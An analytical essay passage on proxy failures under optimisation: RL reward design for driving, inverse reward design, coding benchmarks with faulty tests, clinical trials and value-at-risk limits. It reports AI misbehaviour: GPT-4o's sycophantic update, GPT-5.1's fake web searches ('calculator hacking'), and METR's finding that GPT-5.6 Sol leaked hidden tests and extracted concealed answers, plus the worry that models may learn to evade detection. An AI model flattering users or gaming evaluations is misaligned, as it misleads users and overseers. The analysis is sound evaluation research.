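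To check whether reward functions match people's order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions they could test gave the crash a higher score. The function published with the driving simulator CARLA gives a point for each metre of progress, so by their estimate crashing halfway along a 1 km route scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this sort of comparison into a metric for how well a person's preferences among possible outcomes match those that a reward function implies. According to the paper, the metric can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect their actual ones.

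The other two functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of a crash each would accept. One was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Suppose that the crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, and that a car which doesn't move waits until a 20-second time limit runs out. The scores are then

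- safe crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- not moving: −100 × 0.01 = −1.

If q is the probability of a crash, driving and not moving have the same average score when

0.8 × (1 − q) − 10.1 × q = −1,

which gives q = 1.8/10.9 = 0.165. Driving therefore beats staying put unless more than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this to one crash every 0.11 km. The other function accepts one about every kilometre, which is still 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

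Converting a 20-metre crossing into a rate per kilometre exaggerates the problem, since real trips include long stretches without an intersection. But even with only one crossing per kilometre, the function would score crossing as highly as not moving at a rate of one crash every 6 km. To lower this break-even rate to one crash in 100,000 crossings, which is close to the drunk-driver rate on Knox and colleagues' conversion, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. The intersection paper used 60 seconds when the driver's view was blocked, which lowers the score for not moving to −3 and raises the break-even crash rate to 35%, although a crash is no less harmful.

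A car in training mostly faces smaller choices than whether to drive at all. Saving one second is worth 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a safe crossing. The function therefore favours any manoeuvre that saves a second and adds less than a 0.46% risk of a crash, or about one in 220 crossings. If a manoeuvre adds a risk of one in 300, a designer who watches 100 crossings has a 72% chance of seeing no crash from it. By the rule of three, 100 crossings without a crash would only rule out crash rates above about 3%.

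The calculation shows, without any driving, that the crash penalty is wrong. More ordinary driving would not expose the error, because a trip without a crash gets the same score whether the penalty is 10 or 180,000. Designers use trial and error to correct the faults they can see, which Knox and colleagues suggest may be why they found no blatant loopholes in the published reward functions.

Designers can set a low crash penalty deliberately, because an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues recommend starting with a small penalty in that case and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Some of the reward functions were also never meant for real roads, and one came from a racing game. The survey is therefore good evidence about how researchers write reward functions, but weaker evidence about the software in commercial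 cars.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Crash penalties of 10 and 180,000 lead to the same behaviour wherever a car can avoid crashing without losing any other reward. If the designer only had such situations in mind, the penalty they chose is weak evidence of how bad they think a crash is. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accounted for this in *Inverse Reward Design* with a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true goal only in the environments for which the designer wrote it.

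In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. Let w be the true weights on each type of terrain and v the weights that Alice wrote. The method assumes that

P(v given w) is proportional to exp(β × the true value, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in the design environment),

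where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. In an environment without lava, changing the true weight on lava changes neither the robot's behaviour nor its value. Alice's function therefore provides no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. It does learn about grass, because some weights on grass would make the behaviour Alice chose a poor choice.

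Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step. The direct route to the target takes 6 steps and crosses one square of unfamiliar terrain, while a detour over dirt takes 10. As far as the robot can tell, the unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 points.

| How the robot evaluates routes | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally, with 0 for unfamiliar terrain | −6 | −10 |
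| Averages the three possibilities | −6 | −10 |
| Assumes the worst of the three | −26 | −10 |

Even when the robot is uncertain, it still crosses the square if it averages the possibilities, because they cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it take the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

This caution saves 16 points if the square is lava, but loses 4 if it is harmless and 24 if it is gold worth 20 points. If unfamiliar squares are always either lava or harmless, caution raises the average score only when more than one in five is lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases.

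In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, the method kept the robot out of lava more reliably than following the written reward did, even when the robot received only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both approaches did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had only the classes dirt, grass and target. Following the written reward became riskier because the classifier could label lava as the target. The method's inference became harder because it had to find rewards, defined on the raw readings, that would explain behaviour planned using the classifier's labels.

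These tests involved no human designers, and a later study by Booth and colleagues gives the method mixed support. At least 11 of the study's 30 participants wrote reward functions that worked in the easiest layouts but failed in the hardest, so a robot would have been right to trust those functions only in some environments. But five participants' functions failed even in the easiest layouts. The method assumes that the written reward works reasonably well where the designer tested it, so a robot using it would have drawn the wrong conclusions from those five participants' functions.

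### Proposing edge cases before deployment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) developed a system for gathering more evidence from the designer before a robot's deployment. The system proposes new environments, and the designer revises the reward function if it leads to bad behaviour there.

The system keeps a range of possible true goals, weighted by how well they fit the reward functions written so far. It picks the environment where the designer's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty most. For example, the functions so far may leave unclear whether the designer cares a lot or only a little about keeping a distance from other cars. On a crowded road, the car might have to brake in either case, so the answer would be uninformative. On an emptier road, a designer who cares a lot would want the car to wait, while one who cares less would let it squeeze past, so the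 answer would help show how much the designer cares.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the left lane among obstacles and other cars moving at constant speed. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. With simulated designers, whose true goal was known, the environments the system chose led to better reward functions than random environments did. They also led to better ones than the environments that looked hardest, with obstacles and other cars closest to the car. One of the most revealing environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash. A designer who tests only busy roads could miss such a case. This fits the pattern in Gans's example, where the dangerous answer was rare but didn't look extreme.

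The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. There was no true goal to compare the rewards with, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as leaving the road or colliding. The functions designed with the system's help caused the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the rules. In several of these it narrowly avoided a collision, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

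Fourteen colleagues and one toy driving task are a small basis for conclusions about real cars. The method also needs a simulator and can only propose situations that the simulator can produce, so it will never propose an icy road if the simulator has none. He and Dragan note that the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated when deployment differs greatly from the development environments.

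### Reward functions written by language models

Developers now also use language models to write reward functions. The model proposes several functions, an algorithm trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using feedback on the results. This automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 variations in how they work, of which only four clearly helped. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights, which can't repair a function that leaves out something important. The driving researchers had adjusted weights by hand in much the same way.

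The researchers graded the trained agents with reward functions that came with the test environments, and some of these were also faulty. In a set of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote simple scripts that made a robot hop facing backwards or rock in place. These earned about as much reward, so the reward functions for walking and crawling were at fault. In another simulation, a care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

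The older findings about hidden faults seem to hold for these functions too, although they were meant to serve as the standard. But the evidence on behaviour comes from only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, and it doesn't show whether language models make more or fewer mistakes than people. Such faults are also hard to spot by watching. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for the care tasks, where success can depend on forces that can't be seen on video.

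## Evidence from deployed models and coding benchmarks

Faulty rewards also reach products that millions of people use. Outsiders can then see the failure, and the developer can often name the check it should have run. We usually don't know the full gap between the proxy and the true goal, because nobody scores the true goal on every answer. We also usually don't know how the product would have behaved without the suspect reward, because companies don't release a version trained without it. The public cases include only failures that somebody noticed and a company chose to describe, so we can't use them to estimate how often proxies fail.

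### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

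OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

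Changes that pass separately can fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on clicks, which starts at zero. The frank answer gets the higher total reward with either change alone (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering answer does with both (0.72 to 0.68).

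OpenAI doesn't give the real weights and says only that each change may have played a part. Going back to the old model restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole was at fault, but it isn't good evidence that the clicks in particular caused the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the model.

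The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward was also based on those clicks. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery raises both the training score and the test result. The university had the same problem when it re-examined its top scorer, because exam technique inflated both results.

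In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Feedback clicks record how an answer feels at the time, so collecting more of them would not show whether the advice turned out well a month later.

### Was flattery a rare case?

Flattery seems to have been common, so Fronsdal's claim about extremes, which concerns rare cases that nobody examined, probably does not cover this failure. OpenAI describes the change as noticeable and recognised the problem after watching early use for two days. Even if only 5% of answers had been sycophantic, a tester who read 60 of them would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The testers probably did see the flattery, but nobody had asked them to score it. This looks more like the omitted features of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell than like an unchecked extreme case, except that here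 the proxy rewarded the behaviour that the checks left out.

One could call the failure extremal in a different sense. Clicks may have been a decent guide when answers were ordinarily friendly, and training then pushed the model towards friendlier answers than people had rated before. We can't test this because OpenAI's account doesn't include rates of flattery from before or after the update. But OpenAI already knew about the risk and didn't need to explore unfamiliar cases to think of measuring it.

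Some of the most harmful answers better fit the claim about unchecked extreme cases. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, recounts Bloomberg's report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. If one in 100,000 had an exchange like that each week, that would be 5,000 people, yet an A/B test on a few thousand users would probably include none of them. No one has published a figure for how much more common the update made such exchanges.

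Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results were good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Because the new evaluation tests for a fault that is already known, hands-on testing has a better chance of catching the next one, provided that someone can overrule good A/B results based on what testers find.

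### A favourite word and a fake search

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a much sillier failure that shows the discrepancy in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could choose. It compared answers to the same training problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to be higher for answers that contained either word.

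That comparison comes close to measuring ξ, but answers that mentioned a goblin were probably more playful in other ways too. Since the reward was meant to favour playfulness, some of the difference may be due to that rather than to ξ.

The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. During training, however, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when answers containing it were later used as training examples. A designer who checked the reward only on Nerdy answers would therefore have missed part of its effect. The problem didn't show up in any evaluation or training metric. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had seen a few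 mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them.

GPT-5.1 also developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes OpenAI as blaming a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. If the quotation is accurate, the proxy rewarded tool use whether or not it was useful.

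Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that OpenAI could have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Their method takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. They show that this would have exposed the hacking, although they ran the test when the problem was already known.

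Their forecasts of how often known faults would occur were more mixed. Over several releases in the GPT-5 series, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 behaviours tracked, it did no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 8,500 random replies at the real rate, but would require about 176,000 at the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

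Williams and colleagues point out that even with enough real conversations, the method needs an auditor that can recognise the fault. The checks on the GPT-4o update lacked such an auditor.

### Unit tests as a proxy for correct code

It seems possible to judge code without relying on taste, because a computer can run it. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Let the goal G be 1 if a patch (a proposed change to the code) fixes the problem, and let the proxy M be 1 if the patch passes every test. Each is 0 otherwise. The discrepancy M − G is −1 when the tests reject a correct patch and +1 when they accept a wrong one.

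Suppose an agent keeps writing patches until one passes. One patch in ten is correct, and the tests accept every correct patch and 5% of the wrong ones. The agent needs about 7 attempts on average, and the accepted patch is correct 69% of the time. If the tests also reject half of the correct patches, the agent needs about 10.5 attempts, and the accepted patch is correct only 53% of the time. Overly strict tests therefore waste effort and give wrong patches more chances to pass.

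This problem is worse on harder tasks. If only one patch in 100 is correct, the agent ends up with a correct patch just 17% of the time, even if the tests never reject a correct one. The tests are as accurate as before, but there are far more wrong patches for each correct one.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of tasks built from real problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch has to pass tests that failed on the old code and tests that check that nothing else has broken. The model is given neither set of tests. OpenAI worked with software engineers to screen 1,699 of these tasks and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, both take their tests from the original projects, whose programmers wrote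 them to check one particular fix.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI has since audited both sets in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | Its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged likely faults |
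| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 by AI agents with a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% or 34% |

In the Verified audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. They judged that 49 had tests that required specific implementation details. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another 26 had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 7 had miscellaneous problems.

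The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a good model kept failing. Picking tasks this way is sensible for finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lax, since those let a model succeed. The 16% is a reasonable minimum for the whole set if the reviewers were right.

If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Some of the remaining gains appear to have come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning included a statement that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original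 fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect what a model has already seen more than how well it programs.

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its contamination checks had found far fewer memorised solutions there. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The contamination checks had given little information about the quality of Pro's tests.

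The best pass rate on Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If the agents' count of 200 is right, it must have passed at least 56. Lax tests explain some of these passes. Engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Some models may also have guessed or remembered unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that were only vague.

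OpenAI ran both audits, and it sells models that these benchmarks rank. An outside audit of all of Pro, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives some support. It found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had tests that were too narrow. Excluding tasks where OpenAI's reviewers saw lax tests as the main problem, OpenAI's estimates fall to 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

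### Tests that accept wrong code

Lax tests are harder to find, because nobody complains when a solution passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for them in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write new tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests never ran. They also had it write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, then add tests to catch them.

In one task, a program has to pass a password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches did not convert non-text passwords, such as whole numbers, to text. They passed the original tests, which use only text passwords, but failed the new ones.

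The researchers collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked coding agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. There is little sign that lax tests had favoured the leading group, although under the optimizer's curse the highest scorers should lose the most. The leader lost 16.6 percentage points against an average of 14.6, but the top five lost an average of 14.4.

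The new tests also had faults. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where a new test required some peculiarity of the original fix, and corrected these before reporting the main results. Excluding those 53 tasks entirely leaves 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of all the patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, cites this as a case where tests strengthened to catch incorrect patches can also reject valid ones.

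Estimates of the problem depend on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. The augmented tests in *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project, reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that about 7.8% of passing patches from three agents failed when the researchers ran all of the projects' existing tests. The researchers then generated inputs to expose differences in behaviour between each patch and the original fix, and found differences for 29.6% of patches. According to Wu and colleagues, manual inspection of 77 of these patches found that 22 were wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. In the uncertain cases, about two-thirds of those inspected, even a careful reader couldn't say what the program should do, so there was no settled goal to judge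 the patch against.

These failures fit the claim about unexamined cases almost by definition, since a wrong patch that passes the tests can only fail in cases the tests don't cover. They are weaker evidence about optimisation. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so most of these patches were probably unintentional errors that the tests didn't detect.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that does add optimisation pressure. Agents revised their patches using visible tests that a model had generated, and the patches were then scored on the benchmark's own hidden tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests from 229 to 251, and the number of those that failed the hidden tests from 50 to 64, so failures accounted for 14 of the net 22 added passes. With GPT-4o, they accounted for 13 of the net 22. Before revision, 22% and 33% of the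 patches that passed the visible tests had failed the hidden ones. The agents still produced more working patches than before, so this is a loss of efficiency and not over-optimisation, but a much smaller share of the added passes worked.

### When a model can cheat on the longest tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and reported three estimates (METR, 2026).

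| How METR scores a run in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of human work, and the last is nearly seven weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

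METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

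A run like this doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Scoring it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't, while scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Apart from chance and any cheating that METR missed, the result for a model that never cheated therefore lies between the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of about 24. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a model this capable.

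The estimates are least reliable at the top of the range. If a model passes nearly every task in the set, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, so any estimate of it is an extrapolation. METR already regarded 270 hours as far outside what its tasks could measure reliably. Cheating adds a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. More long tasks would reduce the need to extrapolate but would do nothing about cheating.

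METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR would not necessarily be reassured if future models misbehaved much less in its tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an evaluation before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

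## Evidence from clinical trials and financial risk limits

Medical researchers can randomly choose which patients have a proxy pushed further, then count how many in each group die. Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for a released chatbot.

### Lower blood sugar, more deaths

Doctors judge diabetes treatment largely by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Observational studies had linked each extra percentage point of HbA1c to a 15–20% higher cardiovascular risk, so a lower HbA1c looked like a good proxy for better health.

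The ACCORD trial tested intensive glucose lowering in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, whose average age was 62. Half were randomly assigned to intensive treatment aimed at a normal HbA1c, and the rest had a standard target (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, 2008). Both groups started with a median HbA1c of 8.1%. The figures for non-fatal heart attacks come from a clinician's commentary, *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (2008).

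| | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c target | Below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | |
| Median HbA1c after a year | 6.4% | 7.5% | |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78–1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 186 | 235 | 0.76 (0.62–0.92) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |

A hazard ratio of 1.22 means that intensively treated patients died at a 22% higher rate than the others. That is about one extra death for every 95 patients during the trial. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, about two years early.

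Some outcomes were still consistent with the old association. It implied that a 1.1-point gap in HbA1c would cut cardiovascular events by 14–18%, which is within the range of uncertainty around the 10% reduction in the third row. The treatment would have looked successful if only non-fatal heart attacks had been counted.

The harm was also slow to appear. Death rates were the same in both groups for two years, but in the third year the intensive group's rate was twice the other group's. In a trial a tenth of the size, there would have been about 26 deaths in the intensive group and 20 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

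The true excess may be smaller than 22%. The interval almost reaches 1, and a trial stopped because deaths look high tends to overstate the harm, since bad luck helps trigger the stop. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports no clear difference in deaths from any cause between intensive and standard treatment over a median of 8.8 years from the start. Cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher with intensive treatment, down from 49% higher during the treatment period. Patients' own doctors chose their treatment after the trial, so the follow-up doesn't show what continuing the intensive treatment would have done.

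### The proxy's value or the treatment?

One possible explanation for the harm in ACCORD is that a near-normal HbA1c is itself dangerous for people who have had diabetes for years. This would be an extremal error, because the usual relation between blood sugar and health would reverse below some level. The treatment may instead have caused the harm. ACCORD would then be a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and near-normal blood sugar could still be good for these patients.

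A rough calculation shows how both effects could be present at once. The death rate was 11 per 1,000 patients a year under standard treatment and 14 under intensive treatment. Across all the trial's patients, each extra point of HbA1c was associated with a 20% higher risk of death. If that relation were causal, lowering HbA1c by 1.1 points should have reduced the rate from 11 to about 9. To reach 14, the treatment would have had to cause about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients a year in other ways.

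Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that the trial's extra deaths occurred among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. In the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66% higher risk of death. The strategy therefore seems to have been most dangerous for people whose HbA1c it failed to lower, which is hard to explain if low blood sugar caused the deaths.

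This comparison isn't randomised, though. Standard patients were above 7% by design, while intensively treated patients were above 7% despite their doctors' efforts, perhaps because they were sicker or missed doses. Average HbA1c was at least 7% at 91% of the standard group's visits and 41% of the intensive group's, so the comparison is between the hardest cases in the intensive group and nearly everyone in the standard group. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they warn that events after the random assignment could have influenced the result.

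Other trials also count against the extremal explanation. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, a review, includes a table showing that the intensive group in ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients, reached the same median of 6.4% without extra deaths. Those patients started at 7.2%, so they needed to drop only 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD. An older British trial suggests that the choice of drug matters. Among its obese patients, deaths per 1,000 a year were 13.5 with metformin, 18.9 with insulin or drugs called sulfonylureas, and 20.6 with diet alone. However, a small later comparison in the same trial found more cardiovascular events when doctors added metformin to a sulfonylurea.

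Nobody has identified which part of ACCORD's treatment caused the deaths. NEJM Journal Watch reports that few were attributable to dangerously low blood sugar, although 16.2% of intensively treated patients had a severe episode, against 5.1% of the others. Analyses of specific drugs and of rapid blood sugar lowering did not explain the deaths either. Patients on more insulin died of cardiovascular causes more often, but *Insulin dose and cardiovascular mortality in the ACCORD Trial* (2015) found no significant link after adjusting for how ill they were at the start.

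Another re-analysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reports a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. This adjustment requires assumptions about why they switched that the original comparison does not. The effect may also differ between patients. *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events* used machine learning to analyse ACCORD and a similar trial in veterans. It found subgroups with better cardiovascular outcomes under intensive treatment and others with worse outcomes, each making up 34% of the patients.

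The evidence favours a causal failure, mostly because the extremal explanation fits badly. If the extremal explanation were right, low HbA1c itself would be the danger and doctors should stop at a higher target. If the failure is causal, the danger is the treatment, so doctors can aim for a low HbA1c with gentle drugs but should be slow to add more drugs when a patient's HbA1c doesn't respond.

Healthy people have HbA1c values below 6.4%, so that value is not extreme. Before the trial, however, little data existed on people with long-standing diabetes, a near-normal HbA1c and the amount of medication needed to reach it. A designer who checked only whether the proxy's value was familiar would have missed this gap.

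### A haemoglobin target

People with chronic kidney disease often become anaemic because their kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The drug epoetin alfa replaces the hormone and raises haemoglobin. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, which randomly assigned 715 patients to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per decilitre, close to normal for a healthy adult, and 717 to a target of 11.3. The trial followed them for a median of 16 months.

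The combined outcome of death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure was significantly more common with the higher haemoglobin target. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CHOIR trial* adds that the lower target needed much less of the drug. Patients with the higher target therefore had both higher haemoglobin and more of the drug, and the basic comparison can't show which did the harm. Separating the two effects would take a trial that reached the same haemoglobin by different means.

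A companion trial, CREATE, followed patients for an average of three years. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 19.3% of patients with a high haemoglobin target had a cardiovascular event, compared with 15.6% of those with a low target, a difference that could be due to chance. The high-target patients reported a better quality of life in the first year, so a higher haemoglobin probably had some benefit.

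### A risk limit that ignores the size of the loss

Banks use value at risk as a proxy for their exposure to rare disasters. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as on 1% of days. At that probability, a bank with a one-day value at risk of $2 million expects to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. The measure is easy to explain, and from 1998 regulators let large banks use it to set the capital they hold against market losses.

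It doesn't measure how bad those two or three days will be. Suppose three portfolios lose at most $2 million on 99% of days and differ only on the remaining 1%.

| Portfolio | Loss on the worst 1% of days | Value at risk | Average loss on those days | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3m every time | $2m | $3m | $3m |
| B | $2.5m nine times in ten, $60m once | $2m | $8.25m | $60m |
| C | $8.25m every time | $2m | $8.25m | $8.25m |

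A trader who must keep value at risk below $2 million can choose any of the three portfolios. If B earns slightly more on ordinary days, as portfolios that insure others against crashes often do, a trader with no other limit will choose B.

### What an investor does under the limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational investor behaves under a binding value-at-risk limit. The investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date, while keeping the probability that this wealth falls below a set floor to at most α.

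In a simplified example with invented numbers, an investor has $100 and faces a good year (80% likely), a bad year (19%) or a terrible one (1%). A contract that pays $1 in a good year costs 72 cents today, while one that pays $1 in a bad year costs 26 cents and one that pays $1 in a terrible year costs 2 cents. Relative to its probability, cover for the terrible year is the most expensive.

With logarithmic utility, a standard model of moderate caution, an investor with no risk limit spends $80, $19 and $1, in proportion to the probabilities. If a rule requires wealth of at least $90 with 99% probability, the investor must spend $23.40 to reach $90 in the bad year. The remaining $76.60 is split between the other two in the same ratio as before, 80 to 1.

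| Investor | Good year | Bad year | Terrible year |
|---|---|---|---|
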